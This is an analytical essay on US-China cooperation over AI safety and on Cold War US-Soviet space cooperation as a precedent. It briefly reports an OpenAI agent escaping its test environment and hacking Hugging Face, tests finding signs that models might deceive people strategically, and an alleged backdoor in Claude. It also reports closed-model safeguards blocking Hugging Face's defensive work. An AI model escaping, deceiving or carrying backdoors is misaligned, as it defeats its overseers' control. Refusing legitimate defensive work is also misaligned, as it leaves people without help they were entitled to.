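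Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that some precautions, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide, and expects the two countries to lay the foundation. American and Chinese AI companies also share a reputation, so an American AI laboratory could lose customers because of an accident in China that had no direct effect on the United States. A vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wrote in China Daily that neither country benefits if accidents undermine confidence in AI itself.

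### Terrorists and criminals

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan worries that AI will let small groups mount certain kinds of attack that governments have long assumed only a state could carry out. He calls this increase in their power to do harm "malicious uplift". AI might help a group without a trained biologist find materials and make a pathogen, and thousands of AI agents could search a bank's systems for weaknesses at the same time. Sun Chenghao (2026), who has the same fear about terrorists, suggests in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

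This argument has the widest support. Bessent gave it as the reason for the talks, and *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* (Jiang, 2026) found European and American experts converging on it in February. Advocates in both countries defend it in similar words. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the same collection as Chan, writes that preventing such misuse is "not a concession to geopolitical rivals". Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, told China Daily that cooperation "is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection" (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

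Chan describes a problem of "safety arbitrage", in which criminals look for whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. If American companies refuse to help with a cyberattack, the attacker can try a Chinese model. This problem needs cooperation more than misuse in general does, because stricter rules in one country may just send attackers to the other. Common guidelines would close the gap between the two countries' restrictions. Chan also wants the two governments to share what they learn about people who try to misuse models, because a group that splits its requests between an American and a Chinese service may look harmless to each.

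Common guidelines would work best for models that companies run on their own servers, where they can block a customer. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes conventional weapons easier to control. He supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they are enough. Qi also points to the private companies and individual developers that sit between the state and the criminal. Promises between governments won't bind these companies and developers unless each country backs the promises with domestic rules.

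### A malfunction mistaken for an attack

Xiao fears that as AI becomes more autonomous and opaque, one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for an attack. The mistake would be most dangerous in a crisis, when each side already expects the worst. Chan adds that a non-state group could attack one country and make the attack appear to come from another. Chan proposes a hotline for establishing the source of such an attack before the crisis escalates.

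This argument depends on cooperation more clearly than the other four. Suppose an American company's AI agent, while testing software, broke into the control system of a Chinese power station by mistake. Washington could shut the agent down and fine the company, but Chinese officials would know the intrusion was an accident only if Washington told them and they believed it.

That condition is hard to meet, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The claim would be more convincing if it came before the victim noticed anything, or if it included technical details that the victim could compare with its own records. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger during the Cold War. Werbach notes that their leaders could cooperate despite being adversaries because both saw that a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating.

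### Racing and cutting corners

Careful testing takes time, and a developer who fears losing a race has a reason to skip it. Governments can have the same incentive. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at the American company OpenAI, and Grace Werner argue that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, this incentive could become much stronger, and they might respond with anything from cutting corners on safety to war. Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not aim to threaten the Party's rule. They also consider it inevitable that China will have very powerful AI, since it has the engineers and export controls can only delay its access to computing power. If they are right, the United States can't avoid these dangers by developing powerful AI first.

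Chinese scholars more often criticize the idea of a race. On Capitol Hill, Xue called it inaccurate because companies from other countries might one day overtake the current leaders. Xiao thinks the idea weakens incentives for safety and increases mistrust. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes a paradox in which both countries may become less secure as each tries harder to gain security through a technological lead.

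The Capitol Hill panel considered the most extreme danger, that a country builds AI nobody can control. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe, and no practical method for doing it. Krueger put the risk of disaster above 50% if nobody acts. He said that when he tells people development should slow down, they most often reply "what about China?", meaning that China would carry on regardless. He objected that the US government had never seriously asked China to stop. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, goes further in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calling the belief that China won't slow down one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries.

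A simple game with invented numbers shows when that belief matters. Two countries each choose to be careful or to cut corners. If there is no catastrophe, each gets 5 points when both make the same choice. When only one cuts corners, it gets ahead and receives 8, while the careful country receives 2. The risk of catastrophe is zero when both are careful, 20% when one cuts corners and 30% when both do. In a catastrophe, each country loses L points, whoever caused it.

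The table gives one country's average result after subtracting the expected loss from a catastrophe. For example, a country that cuts corners alone when L is 10 gets 8 minus 20% of 10, which is 6.

| Size of loss | This country's choice | Other country is careful | Other country cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10 | Careful | 5 | 0 |
| L = 10 | Cuts corners | 6 | 2 |
| L = 20 | Careful | 5 | -2 |
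| L = 20 | Cuts corners | 4 | -1 |

When L is 10, cutting corners leaves a country better off whether the other is careful (6 against 5) or also cuts corners (2 against 0). Both therefore cut corners and get 2 each, though they would have got 5 each by being careful. Trust does not help, because a country that is sure its rival will be careful still does best by cutting corners. The two would need an agreement with verification and some penalty for cheating.

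When L is 20, a country does better by being careful if its rival is careful (5 rather than 4), so neither has a reason to cheat if both are careful. If the rival cuts corners, the country does better by cutting corners too (-1 rather than -2). Cooperation now depends on how likely each government thinks the other is to be careful. If a government puts that probability at p, being careful yields 5p - 2(1 - p) on average and cutting corners yields 4p - (1 - p), so being careful is better when p is above one half.

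A government should be careful when L × (1 + p) exceeds 30, where L is the size of the loss and p is the chance that its rival is careful. If L is 25, that chance only has to be above 20%. If L is below 15, even certainty that the rival will be careful is not enough. If L is above 30, the government should be careful even if it is certain that the rival will not be.

Both governments also have to see the danger the same way. Suppose Washington believes L is 20 and Beijing believes it is 10. Beijing will cut corners, and Washington will too if it foresees this. The same thing happens if Beijing privately believes L is 20 but Washington doesn't think it does. The two countries need to trust each other to reach a careful agreement, which can sustain itself only if they share beliefs about the risk.

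Tegmark's argument on Capitol Hill concerned those beliefs. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, he said, but each knew that the other saw nuclear war as suicide. Tegmark expects security officials in both countries to see superintelligence the same way, because whoever built it first would be the first to lose control of it. In the game, this amounts to persuading both governments that L is very large and making sure each knows the other is persuaded.

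Expert opinion shows some signs of moving that way. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk. It found biological and chemical dangers in most of the models and signs that several might deceive people strategically. Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his company's. But researchers do not decide policy, and in September Trump was still dismissing fears about AI as a conspiracy to help China. Even within the panel, Zeng disagreed with Krueger's gloomier outlook and hoped that people could build a "super altruistic" AI.

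Talks can also change what each government expects of the other. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it takes none. American officials should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but a long technical conversation often shows who has worked on the problem. This raises p without requiring either side to trust the other's intentions.

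At an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat who handled export controls at the embassy in Beijing, called dialogue with China a matter of American "self-preservation". She said it shows where China is going with AI and where it has failed, and asked how the United States could exploit China's vulnerabilities if it cut itself off from learning about them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may win over sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to reveal less.

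The game also shows where Sheehan's parallel approach could fail. The approach works without an agreement if each country's precautions reduce the danger even when the other takes none. That is plausible for misuse, because each well-guarded model leaves criminals with one fewer option, but less plausible for loss of control. If one reckless country were enough to create the full 30% risk, restraint by the other would not reduce it. The careful country would face the same chance of catastrophe and also lose the race, so it would do better to race too, however large L was. Governments that fear this kind of disaster therefore need each other's cooperation, and Sheehan accepts that parallel safety efforts might not be enough.

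### Larger benefits for science and development

Cooperation could also bring benefits beyond reducing dangers, an argument that Chinese advocates stress more than Americans do. Fu Ying sees the two countries' strengths as complementary, with American companies using enormous capital to lead in inventing AI and China using its factories and vast market to lead in applying it. In *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, Fu (2025) expects combining these strengths to produce the best results for safe and responsible use. Sun lists projects the countries could start through the United Nations, including climate monitoring, disaster management, smart agriculture and digital tools for basic education. Xue wants them to help poorer countries build their own abilities, and is frightened by the prospect of a few countries and companies holding the most powerful tools while everyone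 else has nothing.

American advocates of cooperation usually have more modest aims. Xinhua reported that John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and the columnist Thomas Friedman told Wang Yi they hoped the two countries would cooperate on AI and provide public goods for the world. The economist Stephen Roach draws a more ambitious lesson from the ISS. Brundage and Werner also look to space, but for an example of American leadership. The United States competed hard with the Soviet Union while building institutions such as Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, through which other countries could share the gains. They think similar openness about AI safety would make American products more attractive abroad.

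Many of these benefits do not require the two governments to work together. Chinese companies already publish models that Americans can download, so some of the exchange that Fu wants happens without a government agreement. Either country can train doctors or provide computing power for poorer countries on its own, and rivalry may make both more generous. In the Newsweek interview, Xie Feng invited the two countries to "compete to offer more public goods to the world".

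The argument also overlaps with China's commercial interests. When Xie objected to an AI Iron Curtain, he also warned against "technological enclosure", and Fu blames the hostile atmosphere on American efforts to block China's technology. Freer trade in chips would help China develop AI and might help the countries that buy its products, but it would also remove an American advantage. The benefits can still be real, but Washington will judge the argument partly by what Beijing wants in return.

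Joint work makes the most sense where each country has something the other cannot easily replace, as in Sun's proposal for forecasting infectious diseases across borders. A model trained only on American hospital records would be poorly suited to detecting an outbreak that begins in a Chinese city, and a model trained only on Chinese records would have the same problem in the United States. More computing power would not supply the missing records, so the two health systems would have to share them or at least let the same model learn from both.

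## Why do critics in Washington and Beijing distrust it?

Even tough critics of cooperation accept part of the case for it. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who ran US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, agrees that a terrorist who used AI to build a biological weapon could bring catastrophe to both countries, and that reducing such risks will require cooperation in the long run. But writing just before the May 2026 summit, McGuire advised Trump to allow talks on safety without seeking an agreement yet, arguing that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith. Chinese critics similarly doubt Washington's good faith because it asks for safety talks while restricting China's access to chips.

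### Relative gains

McGuire expects Chinese cyberattacks and military operations that use AI to become, perhaps soon, the largest threat to the security of the United States and its allies. Relative gains matter so much to McGuire because the smaller the gap between the two countries, the more China can threaten the United States and the more of the world market its companies can win. Trump put it more bluntly in September, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

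This objection is strongest when the two countries exchange something that would make a model more capable. But a Chinese laboratory would learn almost nothing about building a better model from being told that an American model had escaped its test environment. Relative position also matters less in a disaster that hits both countries. A pandemic that killed a million people in each would not change their relative position, but officials in both would still want to prevent it.

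### Promises that nobody can check

McGuire thinks that an agreement limiting China's AI would be "impossible to verify" and that China would probably break it. R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, agrees about verification and advises the government to talk to China but sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* cites two earlier agreements as warnings. Five naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships, but Japan left the system in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

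R Street argues that AI is harder to check than battleships, which inspectors could measure. The number of parameters in a model, meaning the values adjusted during training, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that violates it.

The naval example is weaker than it looks, because Japan announced its departure and remained bound for another two years, which gave its rivals time to respond. The biological treaty is a better parallel for AI because it had no inspections. But Richard Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, judging that the country did not need them, so the treaty required little further sacrifice from the United States. The nuclear pledge of 2024 was similar in that respect. A cap on the size of new models would be much riskier, because a country that kept to the cap would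 fall behind one that cheated.

McGuire also has reasons to doubt China in particular. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China's leaders also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. McGuire says that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing substantive before that crisis. Within a year of it, the two governments agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

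Rivals have occasionally reached agreements without such a shock. In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent and let each side inspect the other's stations. Neither had plans to test weapons there, so neither gave up much by agreeing to the ban. The Chinese strategists also have a point, since a limit that holds both countries at their current levels favours the one that is ahead. This makes a cap on AI hard to negotiate even if both governments are sincere.

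### What Beijing might gain from talking

Some American critics object to the talks themselves. Force Distance Times (2024) argued that China "weaponizes international cooperation on public goods" such as health and the climate, and that Western governments were about to repeat their mistake with AI safety. McGuire thinks Beijing sees a dialogue mainly as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests at the September summit, which is some evidence that China wants to link AI talks to access to technology.

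So far China has not won that relief. In November the Commerce Department tightened the controls, and BIS (2026), the bureau that administers them, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. Bessent's department was therefore restricting China's access to computing power while it ran the AI dialogue. This shows that Washington can hold a dialogue without easing its chip controls, though two months of talks can't show how a future administration would behave.

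The worry about information is better founded, because American companies have the stronger models and a detailed technical exchange would probably reveal more about American work than Chinese work. China has more to share on regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, points to China's system for labelling AI-generated content and its strict rules for companion chatbots. It warns against copying the Chinese approach, much of which conflicts with American ideas of free speech, but thinks Americans could learn from how the rules work in practice.

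Xi may also gain prestige. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought that Trump had gained little from the year's three meetings while Xi had improved his international position. This is more an objection to summits than to cooperation on AI, since duty officers keeping a line open between two agencies would attract little publicity.

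### The record of earlier talks

Both McGuire and R Street cite the one official meeting of the Biden years, in Geneva. McGuire says the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire was close to the talks, but his contrast is slightly oversimplified, since the Chinese team included officials from several ministries besides the foreign ministry. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says Beijing has consistently asked for technical discussions instead of political ones. But Xiao also concedes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that China had not published a clear agenda for the new dialogue, which left Americans to propose most of the topics.

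R Street was just as unhappy with the American side in 2026. It argued that the Treasury should not be setting technical norms for AI safety, and feared that finance officials would negotiate binding commitments because they look good at the end of a summit. That did not happen. R Street had recommended identifying shared concerns, setting up crisis channels and building consensus on military AI. The September outcomes and the Shenzhen understanding follow these recommendations quite closely, and neither restricts what American companies may build.

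McGuire called the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons sensible but "likely a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. Shenzhen also tests this prediction, which will be wrong if both armed forces carry out what Bessent described, but will hold if Beijing never confirms it or "involved" turns out to mean almost nothing.

### Safety talks alongside sanctions

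Chen Xia, a columnist in China's Shandong province, predicted in July that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". In comments carried by Asia Times (2026), Chen said that Washington would not compromise on the access to technology and looser export controls that China wants, and that it sought "maximum political gain at minimum cost" before the midterm elections. Chen also accused the United States of using the talks to promote global rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

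Chinese critics can point to a series of American restrictions. The United States barred the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines in 2019, banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips in October 2022 and extended the limits on chipmaking machines a year later. In October 2026 Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, an order that China's commerce ministry resolutely opposed, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

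In September Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but Washington's rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers of advanced chips must get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several linked sites, and those already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

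China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). However, no public text from the summits included a promise to end chip controls, so the commerce ministry was appealing more to the spirit of those meetings than to their terms.

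Washington's behaviour at home strengthens the suspicion that "safety" means keeping an American lead. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes Chinese experts who ask why the United States leads the conversation when it lacks even a basic federal framework for regulating AI. Others think it should strengthen its own rules first. Trump added to their case on the day of the September summit by posting "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. But the government had done more than the post suggested. In June it issued an executive order and a memorandum that, by Xiao's account, emphasise testing frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure.

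American officials usually defend the chip controls on grounds of national security rather than AI safety, and they say openly that they want to stay ahead. A Chinese negotiator therefore has little reason to see the controls as a hidden purpose of the dialogue, but good reason to scrutinize any safety standard that only the richest American companies could meet.

### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export restrictions on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for national defence or critical infrastructure. Chan Ho-him (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that it could also restrict exports of models with two trillion parameters or more, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Foreign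 customers could still use Chinese models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that Beijing presented this as routine management of technology trade, not aimed at any country. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explained that China used to rely on imported technology and now has some of its own to protect. The commerce ministry also said the controls would prevent misuse and ensure "that AI remains under human control". This weakens the Chinese complaint about American motives, because China also wants to protect an advantage and describes part of the effort as safety. Meanwhile, Washington's November rule formally cancelled a Biden-era control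 on exporting the weights of advanced models, the parameter values needed to run a copy.

### Accusations of copying

The two countries also disagree about whether Chinese companies copied American models. The alleged method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation saves computing power, so a company short of chips has more reason to use it. Bessent said on 21 July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones. The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which, according to Xiao, came close enough to the leading American models to shock Silicon Valley. Bessent then suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry responded by alleging double standards and "AI hegemonism".

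Chinese institutions have made accusations too. China's national vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

This dispute makes it harder to exchange safety knowledge. Testers learn about a model by asking it thousands of questions and recording the answers, and distillation begins the same way. An American company that opened its best model to Chinese testers might struggle to tell an inspection from an attempt to copy it. The governments could avoid this by exchanging methods and letting each country test its own models, though each would then have to trust the other's results.

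An incident in 2026 suggests the harm this mistrust could do. An OpenAI agent escaped during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence. The team turned to an open Chinese model from Z.ai instead. Xiao cites this as a case for international cooperation. It at least supports having other countries' models available, which a cycle of bans would make harder.

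### Pax Silica and WAICO

Each government has also gathered its own partners. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies for AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) says it aims to reduce the world's dependence on China. The first seven members were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), 25 parties had signed the declaration and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that that statement's signatories favour growth over strict regulation.

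China's grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil but no major Western democracy, founded it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that eight more joined shortly afterwards. China pitched it to developing countries as a way to share in AI, and the Shanghai conference where it launched offered them 5,000 training places. Xiao reports that some in Washington see WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica. It cannot have begun as one, because Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Li warned at the time of an AI "monopoly".

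WAICO complicates China's argument that the United Nations should write the rules, because it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Its founding agreement does follow the principles of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Still, Beijing evidently doesn't think that every useful institution must belong to the UN, so it can hardly object to a bilateral channel just because it is outside the UN.

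The demand to include developing countries is harder to dismiss. If Washington and Beijing agreed on common tests for new models, those tests would shape the products everyone else buys. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". But the Trump administration rejects UN rules as a "globalist scheme", so waiting for the UN would produce no rules that bind the United States. The two governments could publish their proposed standards and let other countries comment before adopting them.

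The November chip rule adds licence requirements for five countries through which chips might reach China, including members of both groupings. Two of the five, Indonesia and Brazil, helped found WAICO, and a third, Singapore, was one of the first members of Pax Silica.

### Talking from strength

McGuire sees three ways to make Beijing take safety agreements seriously. Washington could loosen its export controls and hope that China behaved well once it caught up. It could wait for a disaster frightening enough to change Chinese minds. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing every loophole in the controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 to 24 months. McGuire prefers the third option, arguing that if China were far behind and afraid of American AI, it would welcome an agreement that put even modest limits on both countries, and would comply for fear that the US could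 use its superior systems to detect cheating.

The chip figures support this argument. McGuire estimates that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. But after four years of controls, the American lead was still only eight months by McGuire's own estimate, and other estimates from 2026 are shorter. McGuire blames loopholes, including remote access, so the November rule should show whether closing one of them makes a difference. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators expect further curbs to push their companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, pressure would use up American leverage over time.

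The plan also depends on the United States accepting limits when it least needs them. Trump was already reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve a much smaller lead. If China felt seriously threatened, it might act as recklessly as Brundage and Werner fear instead of negotiating.

A less demanding version of the argument needs no such breakthrough. A column on the conservative website Townhall, by an American who visited China as "a skeptic of broad cooperation", proposes a "competition floor". The United States would keep Pax Silica, tighten export controls and try to win, but would coordinate with China on the few dangers that cross borders. Another column, in Jewish World Review, defines success as each side learning enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about those fears, without having to trust the other. Neither idea requires Washington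 to give up its lead or Beijing to accept that lead as permanent.

### How far the objections reach

The objections do not count equally against the four kinds of cooperation.

| Objection | Communication | Exchange of safety knowledge | Agreed limits | Joint projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival may gain more | Hardly | If a method also improves models | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can check promises | Partly, as warnings may be late or false | Partly, as results may be selective | Yes | Less, as partners see each other's work |
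| Talks may serve to gather information | A little | Yes | If inspectors need access | Yes |
| "Safety" may protect a lead | No | If one side writes the tests | Yes | If one side controls the equipment |
| Other countries deserve a say | No | If tests become standards | Yes | If the results stay closed |

Bad faith is the only objection that applies to every form of cooperation. A government that enters talks for prestige or cheaper chips can neglect a hotline as easily as a treaty, and new sanctions can interrupt either. The damage differs, though. If Beijing stopped answering the incident channel, Washington would be back where it was before September. But the United States could lose its lead before it noticed that Beijing had secretly broken a limit on frontier models that Washington was keeping.

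For joint projects, two of the objections are hard to address together. Scientists who share a laboratory can see much of what their partners are doing, which makes verification easier, but they also learn one another's skills, which adds to the worry that one country will gain more than the other. Keeping the teams apart would protect those skills but make cheating easier to hide.

Communication holds up best against these criticisms, and both McGuire and R Street allow for it. But it does nothing about chips, so a Chinese critic such as Chen would still call it toothless.

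## How did the United States and the Soviet Union come to cooperate in space?

President John F. Kennedy proposed a joint trip to the Moon in 1961, but American and Soviet spacecraft did not meet in orbit until 1975. In the meantime, the two countries agreed on easier things, such as exchanging weather data and keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. The fear of teaching a rival too much kept them from flying together sooner, and the same fear now counts against proposals for joint AI projects.

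### Kennedy's offers

Kennedy made his first offers while the United States was behind in space. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, and on 12 April 1961 it put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. In a telegram congratulating the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, Kennedy expressed his "sincere desire" for the two nations to work together in space (National Security Archive, 2021). On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing within the decade. The same day he told advisers to offer the Soviets a range of ways to cooperate, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2025). Less than two weeks later, at a summit in Vienna, he suggested to Khrushchev that they go to the Moon together. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then made disarmament a condition. The public learned of this exchange only in September 1963, according to The Space Review.

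The Soviet Union had little reason to cooperate in space while it was ahead. It boycotted the UN's committees on outer space for three years, Time reported in 1962, and softened only after John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth that February. In his message of congratulation, Khrushchev suggested that the two countries pool their efforts. Glenn's flight was probably the occasion for this suggestion more than the cause, since the official NASA history, *The Partnership* by Ezell and Ezell (1978), traces Soviet planning for such an approach back to a Communist Party congress in October 1961.

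Kennedy replied on 7 March 1962 with a list of modest projects, including a weather satellite system, shared tracking of spacecraft and an exchange of data on space medicine. Khrushchev accepted most of them on 20 March and also proposed an agreement on rescuing astronauts and a rule that countries should consult before experiments that might disrupt other countries' research. But Khrushchev (1962) wrote in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* that building spacecraft together would have to wait for disarmament because military and space rockets work on the same principles.

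The disarmament condition had a sound technical basis, since the rocket that launched Gagarin was a modified intercontinental missile. It still sounds like an excuse, because nobody expected complete disarmament soon. Khrushchev's son Sergei, a former missile engineer, later gave a more specific reason in The World's *Khrushchev's son recalls Sputnik, Gagarin ascent in US-Soviet space race* (2019). He said that in 1961 his father feared American engineers working alongside Soviet ones would discover how much weaker the Soviet Union was, and that this might provoke an American first strike. The Soviet Union led in spaceflight at the time but had only a handful of intercontinental missiles.

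Kennedy tried again in public on 20 September 1963, a few weeks after the two countries had signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. He asked the UN General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and proposed a joint expedition. He was also worried about Apollo's cost. In a statement reproduced by Real Time 1960s, Khrushchev responded in October that the Soviet Union had no current plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon, and he wished the Americans success. Kennedy still ordered NASA to work out proposals for cooperation on 12 November, ten days before he was assassinated.

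Sergei Khrushchev said in 1997 that his father had decided to accept that same month. As Sietzen (1997) reported in *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer*, Nikita Khrushchev thought the Americans would get Soviet technology anyway if they wanted it, and that his own engineers might gain more than they gave away. He also hoped to shrink the army from 2.5 million men to perhaps 500,000. In 2019 Sergei gave another reason, that by 1963 his father thought the Soviet Union was strong enough to destroy the United States and so had less to fear from exposure.

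Both reasons may be true, but the story depends on one man's memory of a decision that his father never announced. Sietzen adds that the Soviet Politburo and the US Congress would both have had to approve the plan. But that December, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint lunar landing without its consent. In April 1964, after Lyndon Johnson had succeeded Kennedy, NASA's administrator, James Webb, reported that Moscow had still not responded to the offer at the UN. That summer the Soviet government approved a lunar landing programme of its own. An editors' note in NASA's collection of historical documents, which The Black Vault reproduces, blames that decision for the failure of every proposal Webb had drawn up.

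### Exchanging data and agreeing on rules

Negotiators made more progress with data than with spacecraft. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences began talks in New York in March 1962 and reached an agreement in Geneva on 8 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. It covered weather satellites, measurements of the Earth's magnetic field and radio experiments with Echo, an American satellite that was a large reflecting balloon. Each country could launch its own satellites and send the other the results, so neither had to show its rockets to the other's engineers. Even so, officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and the Air Force reviewed the agreement before Kennedy approved it.

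The agreement survived the Cuban Missile Crisis that October, and in 1964 Dryden and Blagonravov extended it to space biology and medicine. It produced little at first. Webb told Johnson that spring that the Soviets were not ready for anything more ambitious. He had also drawn up rules for future negotiations, under which both sides would take on comparable obligations, protect their military secrets and remain free to act independently. Apollo-Soyuz later fitted these rules closely.

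The two governments also wrote rules for space through the UN. The Outer Space Treaty, which both signed in January 1967, forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory or placing nuclear weapons in orbit. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon. Article IX includes Khrushchev's idea that countries should consult each other before harmful experiments.

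Neither country gave up much by making these promises. A missile on the ground is cheaper and easier to control than a bomb in orbit, and neither country was about to build a base on the Moon. The treaty also allowed what the two militaries most wanted to keep, including spy satellites and ballistic missiles that pass through space. Verification was weak. Countries may visit one another's stations on the Moon after giving notice, but nobody may inspect a rocket before launch. During these years the Soviet Union tested a missile designed to enter orbit and drop its warhead before completing a full circle. The American government chose not to call the tests a violation, partly because it had no evidence that the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

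The Rescue Agreement of April 1968 put Khrushchev's other proposal into law. A country that learns of astronauts in distress must notify the UN and the country that launched them. If they come down on its territory, it must rescue them and return them safely and promptly. Both superpowers gained about equally from this, because a capsule in trouble might land almost anywhere. But American and Soviet spacecraft could not dock with each other, which made it hard for either country to rescue the other's crew from orbit. The 1969 film *Marooned*, in which the Soviets help to rescue American astronauts, partly inspired NASA to work on a shared docking system, according to CSIS's *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today*.

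### From docking talks to a mission

The Moon landing of July 1969 settled the race and left both countries with less to lose by cooperating. Eleven days later, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, wrote to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, to suggest joint projects. According to Morgan's NASA chronology, *Competition, Cooperation, and Compromise*, American engineers flew to Moscow in October 1970, where the two sides formed three working groups to make their future spacecraft compatible.

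Politicians turned this technical project into a mission. In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, instructed George Low, NASA's acting administrator, to propose an early docking using existing spacecraft. Nixon and Kissinger wanted a visible sign of détente, their policy of easing tensions with Moscow. NASA wanted work for its staff, because Nixon was closing down Apollo and the agency had no crewed flights scheduled between the last visit to its Skylab space station, in 1974, and the first test of the space shuttle.

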